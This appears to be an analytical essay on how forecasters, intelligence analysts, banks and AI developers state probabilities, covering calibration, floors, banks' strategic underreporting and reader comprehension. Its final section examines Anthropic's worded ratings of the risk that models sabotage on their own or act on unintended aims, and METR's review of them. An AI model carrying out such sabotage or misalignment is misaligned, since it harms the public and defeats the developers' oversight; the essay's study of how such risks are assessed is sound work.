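The National Hurricane Center forecasts whether an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Its forecasters choose one probability for the next two days and another for the next seven, each a multiple of 10% from 0 to 100%. In 2025 they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic and 721 for the eastern North Pacific.

The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The seven-day forecasts were too low for stated probabilities of 10 to 30% in the Atlantic and 10 to 80% in the Pacific. The pattern was the same from 2023 to 2025, with the seven-day forecasts biased over most of the probability scale in both oceans.

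Rounding is unlikely to be the cause of this bias. The forecasters round to the nearest ten for both periods, which moves some figures up and others down by no more than five points. More likely, they underestimate how often a disturbance develops after the second day. The center extended its longer forecast from five to seven days only in 2023, so its staff have had little time to learn from their errors. They could use a record of past forecasts to correct the bias, which finer rounding would not fix.

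### The missing 50% chance of rain

Sharp (2012), in *tut tut tut looks like rain*, quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver about the Weather Channel, a commercial American broadcaster. For many years the channel avoided giving the chance of rain as exactly 50%, which might seem indecisive to viewers, and said 40% or 60% instead.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 of the company's forecasts for 42 American locations, collected between November 2004 and January 2006 and ranging from the same day to nine days ahead. The company said "40%" 12,690 times and "60%" 11,535 times, but "50%" only 3,397 times. In forecasts for eight days ahead, "60%" was the most common value, appearing 4,082 times, while "50%" appeared 95 times.

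*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) confirmed that the company avoided 50% forecasts deliberately, because it believed that people would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. But it rains on only about a fifth of days in the places studied, so a 50% forecast means that rain is much more likely than usual. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the policy made the forecasts worse.

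Moving a well-calibrated 50% forecast to 60% adds only 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty. The long-range forecasts had much larger errors. Whatever probability the company gave for nine days ahead, rain followed between 12 and 32% of the time, so its "60%" was at least 28 points too high. Computers produced these forecasts, and the company's meteorologists rarely changed anything more than six days ahead. A user would have done better to ignore the eight-day and nine-day forecasts and assume the average frequency of rain.

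The mixture of good and bad forecasts even made rain more common after a "50%" forecast than after a "60%" one. In figures that Bickel and colleagues published for the US Southeast between 2008 and 2010, the rates were 66% and 48%. The earlier data suggest that lead time explains this. In those data, about two thirds of the "50%" forecasts were for the same day or the next two days, when forecasting is easier, while more than half of the "60%" forecasts were for eight or nine days ahead.

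### Fear of blame or a fault in the software?

The Weather Channel also overstated small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim found that when it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time.

Silver's article attributes this "wet bias" to fear of blame, because people curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic but do not mind an unexpectedly sunny day. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told Silver that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble".

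The company's methods, which Rose also explained to Bickel and Kim, suggest a different cause. The meteorologists edited a description of the weather rather than the probabilities themselves. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for instance, a program made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new description. The program classed every probability up to 29% as "dry", and seems to have treated all of them as nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore publish 20% for a day with a 5% chance of rain without wishing to exaggerate.

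The errors fit both explanations, because the bias was concentrated below 30%, where the software lost distinctions between probabilities and where people leave their umbrellas at home and would be angriest about rain. The later data give more support to the explanation based on the company's procedures. In the warm months of 2005, its next-day forecasts were 6.4 points too high on average. In the warm months of 2009 and 2010, the excess was only 0.6 points, although viewers presumably disliked unexpected rain as much as before. In the cool months, however, the excess rose from 1.4 to 3.2 points, and the later study did not cover same-day forecasts, for which the bias had been largest.

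Forecasters avoided 50% because of a rule, which the company adopted because of how it expected viewers to react. Software probably caused at least part of the overstatement of small chances. Fear of blame may explain why nobody hurried to fix the problem, but the forecasts alone cannot show the forecasters' motives.

### Blank spaces and single percentage points

The National Weather Service, which has no advertisers, had a display rule that worked in the opposite direction. Its summary page never showed a 0% chance of rain and generally did not show 10% either. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as most users probably would. On that basis, the service's next-day forecasts were 1.7 points too low in the cool months and 3.0 points too low in the warm months, and its forecasts for three days ahead were 5.0 and 6.0 points too low. The display rule must account for some of this, because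 every hidden 10% was counted as 0%. Rounding down may account for more. Next-day forecasts between 40 and 80% would have been better calibrated if they had all been five points higher, as one would expect if "40%" covered everything from 40 to 50%.

Even so, the service's forecasts had more skill than the Weather Channel's. Its next-day forecasts in the cool months scored 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the Weather Channel's. Small distortions from a display rule can matter less than the quality of the underlying forecasts.

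A third provider, CustomWeather, stated its probabilities in steps of one percentage point. Bickel and colleagues found that the last digit was usually informative. In forecasts for the first six days, rain was in most cases more frequent after a given forecast than after one a point lower. They could detect such small differences because they had almost seven million forecasts from this company.

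Forecasts stated in precise figures were not always accurate. In the warm months, CustomWeather's next-day forecasts were too low by an average of 6.4 percentage points, the largest such error in the study.

### American and British probability scales

Intelligence analysts forecast events much rarer than rain, and a mistaken forecast can damage a career. Many agencies tell them to use a standard set of words to express probabilities. The American scale comes from ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The British scale is the "probability yardstick" of the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

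| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
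| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The American bands touch, so an analyst who believes exactly 20% could defend either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have six gaps, which together cover about 30 percentage points. An analyst who believes 22% must move the estimate up or down before any term fits. The gaps may spare analysts some arguments about borderline cases, but they also leave no term for an even chance, so an analyst who believes 50% has to report a higher or lower likelihood, as at the Weather Channel.

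The British scale is the better of the two for very small risks because its lowest band has no floor, but neither scale separates a 0.1% risk from a 4% risk.

A probability scale has little effect if analysts don't use it. In 2017 American intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. It included a guide to fourteen probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that none of its key judgements used any of them. The agencies instead stated "high confidence" or "moderate confidence". In principle, these phrases describe how good the evidence is, but readers could easily take them for probabilities. Read that way, the report in effect used a three-step scale. When Friedman and colleagues re-scored the forecasting tournament, a three-step scale reduced accuracy far more than the official scale did.

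The US National Intelligence Council shared Lowenthal's worry about false precision and wrote in 2007 that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If analysts couldn't make fine distinctions, their stated probabilities should correspond only loosely to events.

### The Canadian record

The best public evidence on this point comes from *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. The unit's analysts used a standard table that linked verbal terms to numerical probabilities, so Mandel and Barnes could score their forecasts.

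The analysts were very good at separating events that happened from those that did not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. The analysts' calibration was also good, and their main error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy.

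Fear of blame is a more plausible cause of this caution than a cap on stated probabilities, because the Canadian table allowed analysts to express certainty in either direction. An analyst loses little by saying 75% instead of 95% when the forecast is right, but may have to explain a wrong 95% to a minister. That would fit the greater caution on important questions, though those questions may also differ in other ways. The analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60%, so they were not simply retreating to the middle of the scale.

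Mandel and Barnes then recalibrated the forecasts by replacing the stated probabilities with more extreme ones, which substantially reduced the underconfidence. Suppose that events to which analysts give a 75% chance happen 90% of the time. Reading "75%" as "90%" lowers the average Brier score for those forecasts by 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. The analysts can keep forecasting as before, as long as somebody tracks their accuracy and tells readers about the correction. In a 2018 follow-up based on a longer record, Mandel and Barnes again found that the forecasts were skilful but underconfident.

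Recalibration worked because the analysts' mistakes were consistent and their forecasts already did well at separating events that happened from events that didn't, which recalibration cannot improve. Recalibration also needs hundreds of outcomes. An evaluation team could collect that many only for related forecasts whose outcomes are known quickly, such as whether outside testers will break a model's safeguards within a month.

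### How a bank's estimate becomes money

Banks that use their own models have a financial reason to understate risk. A lower estimated chance of default reduces the capital they need, and shareholders' money is an expensive way to fund a loan.

Under the Basel II rules of 2004, the lowest default probability a bank could use for a company was 0.03%. The final Basel III rules of 2017 raised that floor to 0.05%, with a higher floor of 0.1% for credit card customers who carry a balance from month to month. The table applies the capital formula to a large company's loan with two and a half years left, assuming a 45% loss in a default and the basic 8% capital requirement.

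| Chance of default in the formula | Capital per $100 lent |
|---|---|
| 0.02%, if there were no floor | $0.91 |
| 0.03%, the old floor | $1.16 |
| 0.05%, the new floor | $1.57 |
| 0.5% | $5.57 |
| 1% | $7.39 |

For the safest borrowers, the new floor raises the capital requirement by 36%. But a bank can save much more by understating ordinary risks. If it reports a 1% chance of default as 0.5%, its requirement falls by $1.82 per $100, or about a quarter, and neither floor prevents this.

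The formula also affects where to look for dishonest reports. A release threshold gives reporters a reason to bunch their estimates just below it. Under the capital formula, each small reduction in an estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold, until the estimate reaches the floor, so the bank has a reason to lower all its estimates a little. Estimates would naturally bunch only at the floor, where the lowered ones would be mixed with those of borrowers who really are that safe.

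### Evidence that banks understate risk

Researchers cannot see what a bank privately believes, so they need to compare cases where the risk is the same but the incentive differs. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses such a comparison from Germany. When the country adopted Basel II in 2007, banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved their models. For a while, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement did not. The financial crisis hit both groups, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the incentive from that of the recession.

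Banks systematically underreported risk when their capital requirements depended on it, especially when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the study, the default estimates that banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans under the model-based rules also had higher losses, although the rules assigned them less risk. Banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This is the closest the banking evidence comes to showing that the reports were insincere.

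*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' risk estimates for large American loans that several banks make jointly. Each bank reports its own estimate for the same borrower, so differences between the estimates cannot come from the borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Averaged over a bank's portfolio, the difference in the stated chance of default was as large as one percentage point. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the loans' interest rates, so they contained less information as well as being too low, and scaling them up would not fully correct them.

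Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied how banks report their trading risk in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. A bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about two and a half days a year, so a bank that understates its risk will exceed that loss more often. They found that after a bank's own capital fell, it exceeded its stated losses substantially more often in the following quarter. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

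They also used the capital rules to test the motive for underreporting. Supervisors multiply a bank's stated risk by three to set its capital requirement, and raise the multiplier, up to a maximum of four, if the bank's losses exceed the stated amount more than four times in a year. The benefit of underreporting therefore changes abruptly with the bank's recent record, and banks underreported more when they had more to gain. Punishing inaccurate reports can thus restrain a biased reporter, but only where failures become visible within months.

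### Does the floor help?

The floor on default probabilities does little to prevent the underreporting these studies found. A shortfall of 0.5 to 1 percentage points is ten to twenty times the new floor, so most of it must come from borrowers whose stated risk is well above 0.05%. The floor does limit the most extreme understatement. Without it, a bank could lower a safe borrower's stated risk from 0.05% to 0.02% and save about two thirds of a dollar per $100.

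A stronger justification for the floor is that evidence is scarce. Very safe companies rarely default, so a bank can't easily check its estimates for them. By the same arithmetic as for clean tests, a bank would need about 6,000 company-years without a default, such as 600 companies over ten years, to show with 95% confidence that the yearly default rate is no higher than 0.05%. Showing that it is no higher than 0.03% would take 10,000 company-years. In practice, banks would need more, because defaults cluster in recessions and so are not independent.

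The floor also hides differences between safe borrowers. A bank must hold the same capital against loans to companies with default risks of 0.01% and 0.05%. If the riskier company pays slightly more interest, the floor gives the bank a reason to prefer it. Telling the two apart saves the bank no capital, although it still has a commercial reason to do so. A bank can limit the loss of information by using its own estimate to set interest rates and applying the floor only in the capital formula.

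Basel III also sets an "output floor", which is better suited to limiting gaming. A bank that uses its own models must count the total risk of its assets as at least 72.5% of the standard method's figure, however low its individual estimates are. This limits how much the bank can gain by understating risk, without changing any individual estimate. It can still penalise an honest bank whose loans are much safer than the standard method assumes.

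### Why comparisons between institutions mislead

Comparing institutions that have strict limits with those that have loose ones can mislead when the events they forecast differ in difficulty. In the storm outlooks, tornado forecasts have finer steps at low probabilities than wind forecasts, yet their skill score is only about half as high. Tornadoes are rarer and harder to predict, so the lower score is not evidence that fine steps make forecasts worse. The rarity of tornadoes is also the reason the center allows a value of 2%.

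In the banking evidence, too, it is hard to separate the effect of a floor from the reason for imposing it. Supervisors set floors because they distrust very low estimates, so a portfolio with many floored estimates also has few defaults to learn from. If its estimates proved inaccurate, the floor might have been the cause, or the supervisors might have been right to distrust the original estimates.

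Forecasts can also change the events they describe, though a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. If an intelligence report gives a coup a 70% chance and an ally then prevents it, the forecast will look overconfident even if it was correct. Banks can postpone a default by lending more to a struggling company, which makes a low estimate look better than it was. The problem is extreme for AI risk reports, because a high estimate can stop a model's release.

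Changes to a limit are more informative than differences between institutions. Researchers could compare storm outlooks from before and after March 2026, using the unchanged hail forecasts to allow for differences between years. Countries are adopting the new Basel floor at different times, so a company may borrow from two banks when only one has to apply it. If both banks previously rated the company at 0.1%, and only the bank under the new floor starts to report 0.15%, the floor is probably distorting estimates that were already above it. The proposed laboratory experiment would look for the same effect.

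## How readers take rounded, worded and limited probabilities

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead readers who misinterpret it. Institutions also defend limits on reported probabilities by arguing that readers might put too much faith in a precise figure or lose trust in an expert whose confident forecast fails. Psychologists have tested these ideas, though mostly with probabilities well above 1%.

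### The climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reports probabilities on a scale of seven terms. The lowest, "exceptionally unlikely", means below 1%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people at an American university 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, participants stated the probability they thought the report's writers intended. One group of 65 saw only the sentences, another 67 could also open the official table of meanings at any time, and the other 91 saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

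| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, words only (with or without the table) | Median reading, range printed beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to the middle of the scale than the official ranges, especially at the low end. Without printed numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, more than three times the official maximum of 10%. Printing the range halved that figure, but more than half of the readers still answered above 10%. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences was a double negative, which might have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

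The official table made little difference. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers could have meant. For "very unlikely", only five of the 67 people with the table gave a range entirely below 10%, compared with three of the 65 without it.

A later study found the same problem in 24 countries. Researchers asked 10,000 people about the panel's terms, and 27% read them as the panel intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Adding numbers raised the share to 40%. Numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the rate of correct readings, according to Fordham University.

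Better word lists can also help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists from the way people use the terms, and readers understood them better than the official lists of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence. Budescu (2016) also recommended letting IPCC writers narrow a range when the data allow it, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". Rounding removes such detail, which readers would have used. In the 2009 experiment, when readers saw a narrower range beside "very unlikely", the range they gave in response typically spanned 12 percentage points instead of 20.

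### Do precise numbers make decision-makers overconfident?

Intelligence agencies worry that numeric probabilities convey false precision, which would make decision-makers quicker to act and less interested in further evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 208 national security officials at an American military college and 1,458 people online. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Half saw probabilities in words such as "likely", and the others saw percentages.

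The numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale among the online participants, and by a statistically insignificant 0.10 points among the officials. In a second group of 199 officials, who read only one version of the hostage scenario, support for the raid fell from 5.3 to 4.5 and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Each change was about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary.

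Friedman and colleagues leave open why this happened. One possibility is that numbers let people combine probabilities. In that hostage scenario, the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, and soldiers were "very likely" to be able to rescue them if they were. The numerical version gave 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of rescue, lower than the words suggest.

All the figures in these scenarios were multiples of 5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small risks, for which numbers may well make people less cautious. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark describe a 2014 experiment by Peters and colleagues on medicines whose side effects had a probability of 14% or less. People were more willing to take the medicine when they saw the probability as a number, apparently because the non-numerical descriptions made the side effects seem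 more likely. Numbers had the opposite effect for a more probable danger. In another 2014 study, Doyle and colleagues found that more people recommended evacuating the area around a volcano when they saw ranges such as 73–83% instead of words.

Both results fit the pattern in the climate experiments, where readers took extreme words to mean probabilities closer to the middle of the scale. A decision-maker would therefore probably be more willing to release an AI model after reading "0.1%" than after reading "very unlikely". This is an improvement if 0.1% is a sound estimate. If the team has underestimated the risk, the vague phrase might protect the public, but only by accident, as could any other misunderstanding that made the risk seem larger.

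Having to give probabilities as numbers did make people overconfident. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven terms. The answers of officials who used percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The officials who used percentages also had Brier scores that were 14% worse. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced this gap to between 6 and 11%.

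The weakest estimators caused most of the difference. Among participants with better-than-average scores, the two formats did about equally well. This matches the re-scored forecasting tournament, where rounding helped overconfident forecasters and hurt skilled ones. These results are a reason to restrain or train poor estimators, but not to hide good estimates from readers. Training may take very little time. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study with 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' probability judgements.

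### When the unlikely event happens

An institution may also want a floor to protect its reputation. If it put the risk of a disaster at 0.1% and the disaster happened, the public might never believe the institution again.

Jenkins and colleagues studied how people judge an expert when an event forecast as unlikely happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres from a volcano, that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or both, in either order. They then learned that the lava had gone further. Everyone's opinion of the expert fell, but it fell most for the word alone and least for the number alone. The format accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far opinions fell. Putting the word before the number, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", lost much of the number's advantage. This is a problem for the IPCC,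 because its readers were helped by seeing numbers beside the words.

A second experiment with 243 people found that "10–30%" protected the expert's credibility as well as "20%" did. In a third, with 246 people, the width of the range made no significant difference. But Jenkins and colleagues cite an earlier study of forecasts about a terrorist attack, in which people blamed forecasters less if the forecast was a range. At worst, a range seems to do no harm. The choice between words and numbers had no overall effect on what people said they would do next, such as evacuate a city or pay for insurance.

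These experiments covered only forecasts that failed. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also tested forecasts that turned out well. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). People found the adviser more credible with a numerical forecast if the stock rose (by 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations) and with a worded forecast if it fell (by 0.80 and 0.46). For forecasts of "likely" or about 70 to 75%, the format made no significant difference.

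Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like advice not to buy the stock, and people judge the adviser by whether that advice was good. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the event happening, so the advice is less clear. Jenkins (2018) also set out to test this explanation.

This gives experts a bad incentive. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. Based on the second experiment, using the word would raise the adviser's reputation by 0.46 standard deviations in each of those four cases and lower it by 0.80 in the fifth, for a net gain on average. With a risk of 0.1%, the event almost never happens, so the average gain would be larger. An institution that cares about its reputation might therefore prefer "very unlikely", even though its readers may take this to mean 33%.

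None of these experiments compared reactions to "0.1%" and "1%" forecasts after the unlikely event had happened, but Collins and Mandel's results suggest that a floor would preserve little trust. They found that a forecast's distance from the outcome hardly mattered once they allowed for whether its implied advice had been good. Before a release, "0.1%" and "1%" may well both imply going ahead. If a catastrophe followed, the public would probably be about equally angry with a team that had given either figure. A figure such as one in a million might provoke a stronger reaction, because it can look absurd afterwards.

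### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An expert who is unsure of a small number could state a range instead of relying on a floor. Many scientists and officials fear that this would make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-like texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined effects in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone.

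| What readers judged | Range added | Vague sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made readers see the figure as less certain, as it should, and had almost no effect on their trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced trust much more. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested the range in a real article on the BBC News website, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among 1,531 readers, the range had no significant effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians.

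*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly change trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12.

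People may expect more uncertainty about the future, which is what risk reports describe. Kerr and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, that compared figures for the previous week's deaths with forecasts for the coming week. Giving a range had no significant effect on trust in either case, even though the forecast ran from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. However, they cite another pandemic study in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists.

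Openness about uncertainty therefore seems to have little psychological downside if the expert puts numbers on it. In an interview for Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the researcher Charlotte Dries warns against leaving uncertainty out. She says scientists often did so during the pandemic, and people became irritated when the evidence and the official advice changed without an explanation they could follow.

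### Would readers notice a floor?

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. According to Friedman and colleagues' study of the forecasting tournament, the written report to President Kennedy described the plan's chance of success only as "fair". The general who wrote it expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The general may have been sincere, but he relied on a convention that Kennedy did not share.

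A reader who sees an unexplained "1%" from a team that believes 0.1% is in much the same position. Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers thought a figure no less certain when the word "estimated" came before it, so writing "about 1%" would probably not tell readers that a floor applies.

Explaining the rule somewhere else in the report may not work either. In the IPCC experiment, access to the official table raised the share of readers' ranges that fell within the official ones only from 6% to 13.5%, averaged over the four terms in the table above. A floor is easier to remember than a scale of seven terms, but the result still suggests that readers may not apply a definition even when they can look it up.

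The experiments described here did not compare "1%" with "below 1%". The closest case is "very unlikely" with its official range beside it, and most readers still gave that a probability above the stated limit. The words may have caused that error, so "below 1%" on its own could work better. If readers took it literally and considered every value from 0 to 1% equally likely, their average estimate would be 0.5%, five times the 0.1% the team believes. Readers who took an unexplained "1%" at face value would have an estimate ten times the team's.

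A convention justifies reporting a clamped figure only to readers who know the rule and apply it, and these findings suggest that few readers may do so unless the explanation is right beside the figure. The wording also matters, because "The true figure may be lower" resembles the vague sentence that reduced trust, while "1% or less; our own estimate is 0.1%" gives readers a number.

Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by giving randomly chosen groups the same risk report with the probability written as "0.1%", "1%", "1%" with a note about the floor at the end of the report, or "below 1%". Each reader would state what they think the team believes the risk is, then decide whether to pay for a safeguard that is worth buying only if the risk is above 0.5%. With about 175 readers per version, the study would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard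 deviations between two versions. If readers who saw the note answered like those who saw an unexplained "1%", the institution could no longer claim that its readers understand the rule. The study should include both officials and members of the public, because a convention might work for one group and mislead the other.

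## How AI developers word the risk of their models

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, regularly publishes how likely it thinks those models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It states this likelihood in words such as "very low". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic's reports are therefore the best public evidence on how developers word risk.

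### Labels without numbers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. It does not require these reports to contain probabilities, sets no cap, floor or rounding rule for them, and leaves "low" and "high" undefined. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Anthropic's original policy linked required safeguards to descriptions of a model's abilities, so it did not need a rule about stating probabilities.

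In practice, Anthropic chooses from a small set of phrases, which act as risk levels without published boundaries. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four threats. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the risk of misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports the phrase used for misalignment in the second full report, from August, and a news story on the trading platform Webull reports the one used for automated research.

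| Date | Threat | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by a model | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research that speeds up progress dangerously | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
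| April 2026 | Misalignment | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low, with less confidence than before |

Additions to the basic words are useful. In April, Anthropic added "higher than for previous models" to "very low", so readers could see that its estimate had risen four months before the basic term changed. "Very low" alone would have hidden the increase. But the additions aren't drawn from a fixed list, so readers can't always tell a new estimate from a new choice of words. February's table calls two of the threats "very low but not negligible" and a third simply "very low". Anthropic may have considered the third risk negligible, or a different person may have drafted that column.

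Even attentive readers lose track of such labels. When Anthropic published a separate report on sabotage in February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave the report's conclusion as "low, but not negligible", without the "very". In August, Axios reported that the risk had risen from "very low" to "low", but anyone who had relied on its February story would have seen "low" both times. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes the label for automated research as staying at "low", although February's table has "very low". Anthropic may have added to the confusion, because in its February summary it also called the risks "low" for all four threats.

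### How much one word can cover

If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, a one-in-a-million risk of it means ten expected deaths, and a 1% risk means 100,000. A reasonable person could call either risk "very low". The lowest terms on the American intelligence scale and the climate panel's scale allow a similar range.

The rise from "very low" to "low" is just as hard to interpret. If Anthropic's staff put the border at 0.1%, their estimate may have risen by about a fifth, from 0.09% to 0.11%, or ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to 1%.

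The word may not describe a probability. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains the August report, quotes a definition of risk as expected harm, which combines probability with severity. A 10% chance of ten million deaths and a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths have the same expected toll of one million, but a government would prepare for them very differently. In February, Anthropic attached a number to severity when it gave priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it gave no baseline with that figure. An increase of half adds one percentage point if the likelihood is otherwise 2%, and ten if it is 20%.

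Combining several verbal ratings makes the problem worse. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report considers eight pathways to catastrophe and divides their risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each part, Anthropic multiplies the chance that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. It rates these factors in words. The table shows two possible ways to convert the words into numbers, with harm measured as a share of a full catastrophe.

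| Part of the risk | Ratings in words | If "low" is 10% and "very low" 1% | If "low" is 1% and "very low" 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High chance, low harm, low share unprevented | 1% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low chance, harm not rated, somewhat low share unprevented | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, in some situations | Low expected harm, low share unprevented | 1% | 0.01% |
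| Total | | 2.3% | 0.03% |

In the table, "high" counts as 100%, the unrated harm counts as a full catastrophe, and "somewhat low" counts as 30% in one case and 10% in the other. Neither reading of "somewhat low" is unreasonable, yet one total is almost eighty times the other.

Anthropic then adds the risk from pathways it has not listed and the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, and rates both "low". If "low" meant 10% here too, the overall risk would be above 20%, which hardly anyone would call low. The word must therefore stand for a much smaller number when it describes a whole risk than when it describes one factor in a product, but readers cannot tell how much smaller.

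### What METR's agreement establishes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these judgements. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal team at Anthropic both endorsed the label in the October 2025 pilot but doubted some of the arguments for it.

The pattern was similar for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026. Anthropic had called the risk of sabotage by this model "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed, after its reviewers had read an unredacted version of the report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But the reviewers found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind three of the four general claims that supported the conclusion, and were uncertain whether one of those claims was true. They agreed fully with Anthropic about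 five of eight specific pathways to catastrophe and mostly about the other three.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That short record is weak evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand such releases.

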